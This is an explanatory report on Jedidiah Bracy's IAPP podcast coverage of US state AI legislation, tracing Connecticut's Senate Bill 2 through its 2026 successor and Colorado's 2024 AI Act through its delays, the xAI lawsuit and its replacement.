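# Jedidiah Bracy's reporting on US state AI bills, including Colorado and Connecticut

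## Who Jedidiah Bracy is and what he has published on state AI bills

Jedidiah Bracy is editorial director of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for privacy and AI governance professionals, and hosts its *Privacy Advisor Podcast*. His work on US state AI legislation is mostly recorded interviews. The most relevant is a January 2025 conversation with James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator behind that state's main AI bill. Bracy's IAPP colleagues wrote most of the organization's news and analysis of the bills.

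Besides the podcast, Bracy oversees all of the IAPP's news publications and newsletters, and a team that produces white papers, surveys and guidance, according to the IAPP's profile page, *Jedidiah Bracy*. He joined in 2010 as a marketing and communications coordinator, became a staff writer a year later and has run the editorial side since February 2019, according to *Jedidiah Bracy*, an entry in the business directory The Org. IAPP stories about state bills therefore usually appear in publications he oversees, but he did not necessarily write them.

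The IAPP is a not-for-profit founded in 2000. It has more than 70,000 members in 100 countries, according to the publisher's notes to Bracy's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*. It runs conferences and trains and certifies practitioners, and in late 2024 it expanded its mission beyond privacy to include AI governance, digital responsibility and cybersecurity law. Its typical reader has to make an organization comply with the laws that legislatures pass. The IAPP promises these readers information for "better decisions for your business, job and day-to-day life," and certified members can claim continuing-education credit for many of Bracy's episodes.

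The association calls itself policy neutral, in the sense that it takes no side on bills. An editor's note above Zweifel-Keegan's December 2026 column *A view from DC* says the IAPP runs opinion pieces so that members can hear a range of views. The association can still have a stake in whether bills pass, since it trains compliance staff and has more to teach when states pass more rules. Its legislative analysis is consistent with taking no side, as it deals mostly with what a bill would require of companies and much less with whether the state should pass it.

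### Why states legislate, and in what terms

In late October 2026, the United States still had no general federal law on AI comparable to the EU AI Act, according to Software Engineering Daily's *AI Regulation and What Every Tech Company Should Know* (2026). Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills on matters from deepfakes to chatbots, but very few have become law, as Rice and Zweifel-Keegan noted in *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*. One that did is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires social media platforms to remove nonconsensual explicit images, including synthetic ones, when the person depicted asks. States have used their own authority over consumer protection, employment and insurance to regulate AI.

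Federal politicians have tried to stop state AI laws without setting a national rule. According to Richard Sentinella and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's IAPP review of the 2025 session, a House committee proposed a moratorium on state enforcement of AI-specific regulation in May 2025, and the provision dropped out of the budget package after a long Senate debate. At the end of that year, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to win in court.

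The number of state AI bills aimed at the private sector still grew, from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, when every state had at least one, according to National Conference of State Legislatures counts cited in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, found that about 9% of the bills it tracked became law. Most of those dealt with government use of AI or state investment and put no direct duties on industry. The forum and the conference track different sets of bills, so the 9% does not apply to the 589.

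The bills share a few terms. Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks job applicants, and a hospital uses the rankings to decide whom to interview. The company is the *developer*, the party that builds or substantially modifies an AI system. The hospital is the *deployer*, the party that uses it. Hiring is a *consequential decision*, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or terms for, things like work, housing, credit, education or health care. Under Colorado's 2024 law, the program is a *high-risk AI system* if it makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making it. (The EU AI Act defines the same phrase differently.) If the rankings unlawfully disadvantage applicants because of a protected characteristic such as race or age, the result is *algorithmic discrimination*.

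Colorado's 2026 law and California's privacy regulations both call the decision tools they cover *automated decision-making technology*, or ADMT, though each defines the term in its own way. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators usually identify it by the computing power or money used to train it. Frontier-model laws address catastrophic risks, such as help in making weapons of mass destruction, so they normally wouldn't cover the hospital's ranking program, even if it treated applicants unfairly.

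### The interviews, 2024 to 2026

Bracy covered privacy law and the EU AI Act before he turned to state AI bills. The list of contributions on his IAPP profile, which runs to about the spring of 2024, includes roughly a dozen articles and episodes on the EU AI Act. Its state-level entries are about privacy, covering California's Proposition 24 and Delete Act, Virginia's privacy law, and a privacy bill in Ohio. It includes no story on a Colorado or Connecticut AI bill. Five podcast episodes from late 2024 onward relate to state AI law.

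| Date | Guest | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Keir Lamont, Future of Privacy Forum, and David Stauss, then at the law firm Husch Blackwell | State privacy law in 2024; rulemaking and enforcement to come |
| December 13, 2024 | Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin | Digital policy in 2024, including AI governance |
| January 31, 2025 | James Maroney, Connecticut state senator | His privacy work, a multistate group of AI policymakers, and Connecticut's AI legislation |
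| January 9, 2026 | Omer Tene | Digital policy in 2026, including state privacy and AI legislation |
| February 6, 2026 | Tom Kemp, executive director of California's privacy agency | Privacy enforcement, including rules on automated decisions |

Only the Maroney episode is mainly about state AI legislation. The other four cover it as one topic among several, or approach it through privacy law. None of the five guests represented a bill's opponents, or the job applicants and tenants the bills are meant to protect. This choice of guests suits an audience of compliance staff, who want to hear from people who write, enforce or interpret the rules.

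The earliest of the five, *2024 in US state privacy law*, is Bracy's conversation with Lamont and Stauss at an IAPP conference in Los Angeles. Seven states had passed comprehensive privacy laws that year, bringing the total to 19. The guests thought 2024 had also ended a period in which most states worked from one standard framework, derived from a draft privacy act in Washington State. Lamont called this period the "Pax Washingtonia," after the Pax Romana, the long internal peace of the Roman Empire. The three then discussed what to expect from enforcement and from rulemaking, in which an agency fills in the detail of a statute.

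The phrase describes something useful to Bracy's listeners, because when states copy one text, a company can build a single compliance program and make small adjustments for each state. Otherwise, the company has to study each new law separately, and a term such as "sensitive data" may cover different things in different states. Washington itself was not part of the peace named after it. Two years later, in *Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement*, Bracy (2026) quoted Nick Brown, the attorney general, as saying that the state was "behind where we should be" on comprehensive privacy legislation. Washington had mostly passed laws for particular sectors instead.

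Lamont's idea can also be applied to the AI bills, though the episode notes do not record either guest doing so. Colorado's 2024 law was the obvious candidate for a template. Virginia's legislature passed a similar but lighter bill in 2025, and the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum found that lawmakers moved that year from broad frameworks like Colorado's toward narrower disclosure rules for particular uses, and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan judged omnibus proposals even rarer in 2026. So there was never a long peace on automated decisions, because states did not adopt a common template. Frontier models are the exception, because New York agreed to bring its law close to California's.

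Lamont and Stauss also wrote a two-part series for the IAPP on the same legislative year, with an editor's note pointing readers to their discussion with Bracy. The series' second subject, covered in *Retrospective*, was laws aimed at one kind of data, industry or technology. Some of these laws are old, such as the Illinois statute on biometric information, but *Retrospective* dates their rapid growth to the end of the 2022 session, when California enacted its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which covers children's use of online services. In 2023, Washington passed its My Health My Data Act, Oregon and Texas passed data broker laws, and Connecticut added provisions on health data and children to its privacy act. In 2024, children's privacy and safety drew the most attention, and legislators also introduced hundreds of AI bills.

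On this account, AI bills were the latest in a series of targeted technology laws that had begun two years earlier, which helps explain why a privacy association covers them. Stauss and Lamont give a more direct reason, citing IAPP research that indicated companies were looking to their privacy staff to handle AI compliance. A privacy officer who had just dealt with Washington's health-data law was likely to be assigned Colorado's AI law next.

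Tene, who advises companies on data protection and AI, regularly joins Bracy at the turn of the year to look back or ahead, as he did for 2020 and 2023. The show notes for their December 2024 episode listed the emergence of AI governance, enforcement over location data, children's online safety and new kinds of privacy litigation, but not state AI bills. The January 2026 notes did list "US state privacy and AI legislative activity," along with geopolitics, children's privacy and digital reform in the EU. Show notes are weak evidence of what the two discussed for forty minutes, but the change is consistent with a year in which legislators introduced nearly 600 AI bills.

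### The 2026 laws and the work of colleagues

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on May 14, 2026, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI act on May 29, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. No known article or episode by Bracy covers either law. As of late August, the 2026 episode list of the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* had only one entry after April 10. That episode, Bracy's *All things Canadian digital policy*, is a June conversation with Kris Klein about Canada's AI strategy and privacy bills. His October article on Washington's attorney general is about privacy law.

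S&P Global's article comparing the new Colorado and Connecticut laws quoted Ashley Casovan from the IAPP, rather than Bracy. Casovan joined the association to lead its AI Governance Center. The same coverage quoted Rachel Marmor, a lawyer at Holland & Knight (2026), who said that Colorado's law covers more types of consequential decision than Connecticut's employment provisions, while Connecticut's law addresses more AI issues overall.

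Within the IAPP, staff writers such as Caitlin Andrews reported on the bills as news. Zweifel-Keegan, the managing director of the Washington office, wrote the session reviews with research fellows, Sentinella in 2025 and David Botero in 2026. The IAPP's profile, *Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, CIPP/US, CIPM*, describes his job as engaging with business, civil society and government. His column, *A view from DC*, is labeled opinion. Bracy usually hosts the podcast, but staff writer Alex LaCasse guest-hosted an episode on AI governance in November 2025.

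For the legal content of a bill, the more useful IAPP product is a chart, the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). It sorts private-sector bills by a dozen mechanisms, including impact assessments, labeling, third-party review and a right to opt out or appeal. Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan explain that it leaves out laws for single sectors, such as those on hiring tools, and marks voluntary measures the same way as mandatory ones. A bill that only offers legal protection to companies with a risk management program can therefore look as demanding on the chart as one that requires such a program.

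### What an interview with a sponsor can establish

Maroney was an unusual guest for this subject because he was writing the bill. A sponsor can explain which harm he wanted to address, what he gave up to win votes and what he plans to introduce next. Much of this never appears in official documents, but a recorded interview is good evidence of it.

A sponsor's description of a bill is poor evidence of what the law does. Courts and regulators begin with the enacted text, which may have changed several times since the sponsor described it. If a senator believes that his bill exempts small employers, the way to find out is to read the exemption. A sponsor is also not a reliable source for opponents' arguments, so a business group that thinks the duties too costly, or a civil rights group that thinks them too weak, needs to be heard directly. The IAPP's policy neutrality does not ensure this,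 since it governs what the association endorses, and guests remain free to argue for their bills.

The published notes to the five episodes mostly list topics. The only opinion on legislation they attribute to any guest is Lamont and Stauss's judgment on 2024. The IAPP's *US state AI legislation in 2025*, the page that introduces the Maroney interview, contains a forecast that state AI bills would "proliferate in 2025," but this comes from the introduction, not from Senator Maroney. The forecast was right about the number of bills. Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate that year, but the session ended before the House voted on it.

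## Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 and James Maroney's multistate working group

Bracy's interview with James Maroney came out on January 31, 2025, eleven days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The IAPP's introduction, which carries Bracy's name, predicted that neither privacy nor AI legislation would get far in Washington, given "a divided Congress" and an executive branch with a "deregulatory posture." States would therefore pass their own laws. (Republicans held both chambers, so "divided" presumably refers to their narrow majorities.)

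Maroney had helped write Connecticut's privacy law, the fifth comprehensive one in the country. He was drafting an AI bill and belonged to a working group of more than 200 state lawmakers and other officials. The episode's introduction listed all three as topics. Its page links to the audio but has no transcript, though Maroney discussed many of the same topics publicly elsewhere, including at two IAPP conferences.

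### How the working group operated

The group grew out of Maroney's work on Connecticut's privacy bill, when he began comparing notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator working on that state's privacy act. Maroney told the IAPP's first AI governance conference in 2023 that legislators tend to end up in a "state silo," according to the IAPP's account of his talk. By then, about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states were part of the informal, biweekly group. They shared expertise and tactics for passing bills. Many had no background in technology, so they looked for existing bills to copy and relied on a few members with relevant experience, including one who had worked at Microsoft.

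Maroney told the conference that states should pass similar laws because lawmakers would write better policy together than they would alone, and because aligned definitions would make it "a little easier for you guys to comply." He also warned that the 2024 election year would produce bills that "pander" to "flavor of the month issues," and urged the audience to tell legislators how hard a given bill would be to follow.

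The Future of Privacy Forum became the group's convener and by October 2024 counted over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states in it. Maroney chaired a bipartisan steering committee with members from Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Minnesota, New York, Texas and Virginia, according to Pluribus News, and meetings alternated between expert briefings and closed sessions for lawmakers. In an open letter that the IAPP published, members said they would release draft model bills by early January 2025 and take comments on them. They also said that one member's model did not imply endorsement by the others.

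Bethany Abbate of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, testified to Maroney and his colleagues on January 27, four days before Bracy's episode appeared (*Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, testified on a Texas bill, a Connecticut bill and a multistate framework that other lawmakers could use.

The group could not enact laws, so shared language spread only when members introduced it in their own states. *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2*, by the government relations firm MultiState, recounts that Colorado modeled its 2024 law on Maroney's bill of that year, and that Maroney promised to keep his 2025 bill "as close as possible to the Colorado bill." The firm was then tracking similar bills in 10 states. Connecticut's 2025 draft and the first version of Virginia's bill both included the idea of an "integrator,"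 a company that builds someone else's AI system into its own product. Virginia's lawmakers later removed it.

The states' versions diverged. Colorado counted an AI output as a "substantial factor" if it assisted in making a decision, while Connecticut's 2025 draft required that it alter the outcome. If a recruiter looked at a program's ranking of applicants but would have interviewed the same people anyway, the ranking could count in Colorado but not in Connecticut. A company would still have had to study both laws, which Maroney had hoped to prevent.

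### Criticism of the group, and the loss of its convener

On its page *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, the Future of Privacy Forum called itself a "neutral facilitator" and said that lawmakers set the agenda. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the US Senate Commerce Committee, disputed this in an April 7 letter to the forum (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He accused it of advocating state laws that "mirrored strict EU-style AI regulations," as quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz attacks Future of Privacy Forum AI advocacy* (2025), and was investigating whether it had used federal grants to do so. In an interview at an IAPP summit for Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*, Maroney replied that the forum was "purely providing administrative support."

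Maroney's description understates the Future of Privacy Forum's involvement. In its review of state AI bills, the forum wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals." When Senate Bill 2 passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024, Tatiana Rice, then the forum's deputy director for US legislation, called it "groundbreaking" and looked forward to refining the framework with Maroney. The forum clearly favored this approach to regulation, but none of this shows that it misused grants or controlled the working group, whose steering committee included lawmakers from Texas, Florida and Alaska.

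Other critics focused more on what the bills would do. Free-market groups thought the required assessments would slow innovation and deter new companies, according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*. Consumer groups thought companies could escape the duties too easily, because the bills waived them where there was "sufficient human review," and an employer might have one person approve whatever the software recommended. In *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*, the Consumer Federation of America objects to overbroad exemptions and defenses, among other things, and asks for a private right of action, which would let individuals sue.

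Connecticut's 2025 committee draft partly addressed the point about human review by requiring the reviewer to have "meaningfully considered" the data and to have authority to change the output. But only the attorney general could enforce the bill, so a rejected applicant who suspected that the reviewer had simply clicked "approve" could not have sued the employer under it.

The forum had stopped coordinating the group by February 25, 2025, less than four weeks after Bracy's episode. That was six weeks before Cruz's letter, so the letter cannot have caused the forum to leave. In April, Maroney said the group was "on pause" and would continue with a new convener. Members were still working together in May, when Maryland senator Katie Fry Hester said they were preparing an open letter against the proposed federal moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In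 Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, has since reported that Princeton University's technology policy center took over as convener.

### What Senate Bill 2 would have required

Maroney's first AI law, in 2023, dealt mostly with state agencies' use of AI. Senate Bill 2, in 2024, would have extended regulation to private companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* summarizes the version that passed the Senate. The earlier example of a hospital that uses a software company's program to rank job applicants shows how the bill would have worked.

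The software company, as developer, would have had to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It would also have had to give the hospital documentation on the program's intended uses, its training data and the steps taken to reduce risk. The hospital, as deployer, would have had the same duty of care. It would also have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment, a written study of what the program does and whom it might harm.

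The hospital would have had to tell applicants before the decision that it was using the program. Anyone it turned down could have gotten an explanation, corrected the personal data involved and appealed to a human reviewer. Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, and companies would have had a defense if they followed a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any business whose AI system interacted with people would also have had to tell them they were interacting with AI.

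The 2025 committee version kept this structure but added detail, including duties for integrators and for developers of general-purpose models, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). A developer that discovered its system had probably discriminated against at least 1,000 consumers would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the system's users. A company that met the bill's specific requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. The committee version also narrowed the right to appeal to cases in which the underlying data was wrong, so an applicant whom the program ranked low for a bad reason could not have appealed if the data was accurate.

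Maroney was also trying to resolve a conflict between bias testing and privacy law. To check a hiring program for racial bias, a company needs to know applicants' race, but strict data minimization rules require it to collect as little data as possible. He told Privacy Daily that the two aims were "at odds" and that he wanted Senate Bill 2 to give guidance on collecting data for testing.

In May 2025, the Senate removed most of the bill's core requirements. Its main amendment deleted the duty of reasonable care and the separate sections for developers, integrators, deployers and general-purpose models, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended text. Deployers still had to give notice before a decision, give the main reasons for an adverse one, and allow correction and a limited appeal. The amendment also exempted health care providers covered by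 HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from these disclosure rules, so the hospital in the example would have owed its applicants nothing under them.

The amended bill's definition of a consequential decision left out private health care and insurance, which the committee version had covered. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) still listed health care among the decisions that would require disclosure.

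| | 2024, Senate | 2025, committee | 2025, Senate | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Jobs, education, lending, housing, health care, insurance and others | Much the same, without criminal justice | Jobs, education, lending, housing, legal and public services | Jobs only |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company impact assessments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
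| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Correction of data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appeal | Yes | If data was wrong | If data was wrong | No |

### Governor Lamont's objections

The Senate passed the 2024 bill 24 to 12 on April 24, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Maroney argued that light regulation of social media had let it harm society over the previous 15 years, and that the state should not wait as long to regulate AI, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened to veto the bill, and it stalled in the House.

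Lamont worried that regulation would stifle innovation and send AI startups to other states. His economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, explained the objections more fully at a hearing on the 2025 bill. According to the *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) of the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee, O'Keefe thought it risky to regulate a technology early and feared that companies would leave the state rather than comply. He called the antidiscrimination provisions unnecessary because the state could strengthen its existing laws. If Congress did nothing, he preferred a regional approach.

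Tanya Hughes, who directed the state's human rights commission, supported the bill. She testified that AI systems learn from data shaped by past discrimination, so avoiding bias takes consistent oversight. Her testimony points to a gap in O'Keefe's argument. Discrimination law already forbids employers from rejecting people because of their race, but an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her is unlikely to file a complaint. Senate Bill 2 would have required companies to check for bias themselves.

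O'Keefe wanted a regional approach, which could have helped Maroney, who had spent two years building a multistate one. MultiState thought similar laws elsewhere could ease Connecticut's fear of being an outlier. But by the time the Connecticut Senate voted in May 2025, Virginia's governor had vetoed his state's bill, and only Colorado had enacted a broad law of this kind. In April, Lamont still opposed Senate Bill 2 as written, and Maroney hoped to find "a middle ground." The Senate's cuts in May brought the bill much closer to the governor's position, but the House still did not vote on it.

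### The law Connecticut passed in 2026

The compromise came a year later as Senate Bill 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, now Public Act 26-15. LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026) shows that it passed the Senate 32 to 4 on April 21, 2026, and the House 131 to 17 on May 1, and that Lamont signed it on May 27. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the signing date as May 29. The June 2 event was a ceremony, which the Connecticut Senate Democrats had announced the day before.

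The act covers much more than automated decisions, and its main duties for companies start on different dates:

- **October 1, 2026:** Companies that sell AI subscriptions must disclose key terms. Providers of image, audio or video generators with more than a million monthly users must, where reasonable, embed data showing that AI made or altered the content. Frontier developers may not punish staff who report catastrophic risks, and the largest need an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027.
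- **January 1, 2027:** Operators of AI companions, chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, must detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help. They must also take measures to stop companions from engaging minors in romantic interactions or feigning distress when a minor tries to leave.
- **October 1, 2027:** Employers must give notice when they use automated tools in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal.
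- **January 1, 2028:** Rules for minors on social media begin, according to the law firm BCLP. They include age checks and parental consent for addictive algorithmic feeds.

The hiring sections are the closest successor to Senate Bill 2. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires an employer using such a tool to notify the applicant before the decision. The notice must give the tool's trade name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyzes, where the data came from and how the tool will assess it. The developer must supply the information the employer needs for the notice. These sections have no exemption for health care providers, so the hospital would have to give notice after all.

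These sections give a rejected applicant no right to an explanation, correction or appeal. The committee's draft in early April required employers to give reasons and to let people correct data they had not supplied themselves, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). The final text requires neither, though Marmor and colleagues describe both duties as part of the enacted law.

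The legislature handled discrimination much as O'Keefe had recommended. It amended the existing employment discrimination statute so that an employer cannot cite the software as a defense, and it allowed courts and the human rights commission to consider whether the employer had tested for bias. This gives employers a reason to test without requiring it. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules, and may offer employers 60 days to fix violations that occur before the end of 2027, a period that includes the first three months of the hiring duties.

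Several other parts of Senate Bill 2 survived. The state will set up an online AI academy and plan a regulatory "sandbox," in which companies can test products under lighter rules. Employers that must give notice of mass layoffs also have to disclose whether AI played a part.

Lamont said the new law "strikes a good balance" between protecting people and promoting innovation, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). His office had written the bill with Maroney and Attorney General William Tong. BCLP's lawyers thought concern about children online had probably helped it pass. Business lobbying also narrowed the bill. In *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), CBIA, the state's main business association, said it had worked to "narrow, clarify, or limit" provisions on hiring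 and other matters, but it still objected to the greater risk of litigation.

### The January 2025 forecast in hindsight

Bracy's introduction was right about why states would act. When Lamont signed the bill sixteen months later, he said Connecticut could "no longer wait for Washington." The forecast covered the number of bills but not their strength. Connecticut's bill grew weaker on automated decisions with each version, in line with the national shift toward narrower disclosure rules that Gluck, Do and Rice found in *The State of State AI* (2025).

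The introduction also treated federal politics mainly as a reason for inaction in Washington. Within four months, Cruz was investigating the working group's former convener and House Republicans were trying to suspend enforcement of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that Connecticut then legislated despite Trump's executive order against burdensome state rules. These federal actions don't explain why Senate Bill 2 failed in 2024, before Trump returned to office. A governor of Maroney's own party stopped it by threatening a veto.

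## Colorado's 2024 AI Act, its delays and its replacement

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had doubts about state AI regulation similar to Ned Lamont's, but he signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024. The bill, whose main sponsor was Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, became the first US law to regulate high-risk AI systems across many sectors. Companies were due to start complying on February 1, 2026, but legislators later moved the date to June 30. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

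Bracy is not known to have written an article about either law. One of his podcast guests, Keir Lamont, co-wrote a detailed brief on the 2024 law, but the published episode notes don't mention any discussion of it. The IAPP's known coverage came mostly from Bracy's colleagues. Caitlin Andrews reported on the fight over delaying the 2024 law, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan compared the replacement with California's rules in a November 2026 opinion column. The IAPP's news report on the bill's passage in May 2024 has no confirmed author.

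### What Senate Bill 24-205 required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined high-risk systems as those that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. To be a substantial factor, a system had to be able to change the decision, even if it did not do so in a given case. The law did not cover spreadsheets, spam filters or calculators unless they made these decisions or were a substantial factor in them.

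The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, thought this would work as a proportionality test. A company would not have broken the law just because its tool was biased. The attorney general would have considered whether its precautions were reasonable given the circumstances and industry standards. A company that met the act's specific requirements had a rebuttable presumption in its favor, as in Connecticut's 2025 committee draft.

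For developers, those requirements were mostly about documentation, much as in Connecticut's bill. A developer had to describe a system's uses and training data, and tell its customers how it had checked that data for bias, how it had tested the system for performance and discrimination, what limitations it knew of and how a person should monitor the system in use. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. It could withhold trade secrets, which consumer advocates saw as a loophole.

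Deployers had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the system. They also had to review each system annually for discrimination and publish a summary of the systems they used.

Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program, the assessment and the published summary if they used a system as its developer intended and didn't train it on their own data. They also had to share any comparable assessment the developer had given them. Maroney had defended a similar exemption in Connecticut by pointing to small businesses that buy off-the-shelf hiring tools. Rice and colleagues noted that the Federal Trade Commission took a different view when it acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing.

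A deployer that discovered its system had caused discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. A developer that learned of such a problem, from its own testing or a credible customer report, had 90 days to notify the attorney general and every known deployer. Developers objected that they were badly placed to detect discrimination by their customers. It was also unclear whether they would have to report every individual case or only a pattern affecting a protected group.

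Only the attorney general could enforce the act. It made a violation an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection law and set no separate fine. A company had a defense if it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Insurers subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks under equivalent supervision. Some federally approved systems were exempt.

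### Polis's reservations

The IAPP's May 2024 news report described the bill as a potential model for other states and noted that Polis, a former tech entrepreneur, had not taken a position on it. Rodriguez had reassured colleagues in April that Colorado would not be acting alone because he was working with Maroney, but Connecticut's bill stalled within weeks, leaving Colorado on its own. Rodriguez also argued against waiting, saying that "every year we wait it gets harder to unravel."

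When Polis signed the bill, he raised concerns about its effect on innovation and competition in the state and urged legislators to focus the law on intentional discrimination. The act appeared to cover disparate impact too, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. For example, a hiring program might mark down applicants with career gaps and so unintentionally reject more women. A law limited to intent would miss many such cases, and federal regulators and civil rights advocates argued that any rule against AI discrimination had to cover them.

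A companion bill created a task force to propose changes before the law took effect. In a joint letter in June 2024, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to address some of the concerns and indicated they were willing to delay enforcement.

### The case for delay

A bill to amend and postpone the law failed in the regular 2025 session. Andrews (2025) reports in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* that Polis then put the law on the agenda of a special session starting August 21. He asked legislators to make the law "simpler and less expensive to implement" and to consider allowing more time. The state was facing federal funding cuts, and he cited the law's fiscal cost and its effect on the economy.

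Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, warned that regulation could make AI too difficult for businesses to use. She supported delay to let the parties reach a broader consensus, but admitted that her members disagreed on what a "friendly" bill would contain. David Stauss, the privacy lawyer and former guest of Bracy's, told Andrews that the regular-session bill had failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for how customers used a model.

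The law's supporters thought businesses were using the talks to weaken it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, the state's labor federation and the advocacy group Towards Justice said tech companies and investors had "moved the goalposts." They noted that the same companies were lobbying Congress for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and argued that delay would reward these tactics. Stauss's account partly supports them. He recalled that when the bill passed, critics mainly called it too friendly to business, and that startups and venture capitalists turned against it almost immediately afterward.

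The act already made some concessions on cost, such as letting one impact assessment cover several similar systems and accepting assessments done under other laws. The complaint about vague duties is harder to answer, because the act required "reasonable care" without specifying which bias test a company should run or how much bias is too much. New York City's hiring law does prescribe audits, but Rice and colleagues reported criticism that it imposed undeveloped standards or the wrong metrics. Colorado's act let companies choose suitable tests, though civil society groups worried that they would pick tests they could pass.

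The special session changed only the start date, moving it to June 30, 2026. The delay gave the parties a full regular session to negotiate, but also gave opponents time to go to court.

### xAI's lawsuit and the enforcement pause

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to block the 2024 law. xAI argued that the discrimination provisions would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to rework their models' outputs to match the state's views, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). In the complaint, quoted by HR Dive, xAI accused Colorado of trying to build the state's "preferred views" into AI systems themselves. The company also brought Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection claims.

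The US Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later, in its first attempt to strike down a state AI law under Trump's December 2025 executive order. It alleged that the law compelled and authorized discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. "Authorized" probably refers to an exception that let companies use AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado could have answered that the act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact and so largely repeated existing law.

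Weiser, the defendant, instead joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case, since legislators might soon replace the law. He and Polis had both expressed reservations about the law and worried about a "state-by-state patchwork" of regulation, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung protected companies from investigation and penalties for any violation occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The order followed the parties' joint request, so it is little evidence of whether the law was constitutional.

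The pause mattered even after Polis signed the replacement, because the 2024 law is not repealed until January 1, 2027. Its duties therefore formally began on June 30, 2026, and apply for six months. Only Weiser had the power to enforce them, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that he confirmed he would not do so that summer.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the only known report on the suit from October, said that the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could also delay the new law. xAI would probably have to amend its complaint first, and its main free speech argument would then be weaker because the new law contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

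### Senate Bill 26-189

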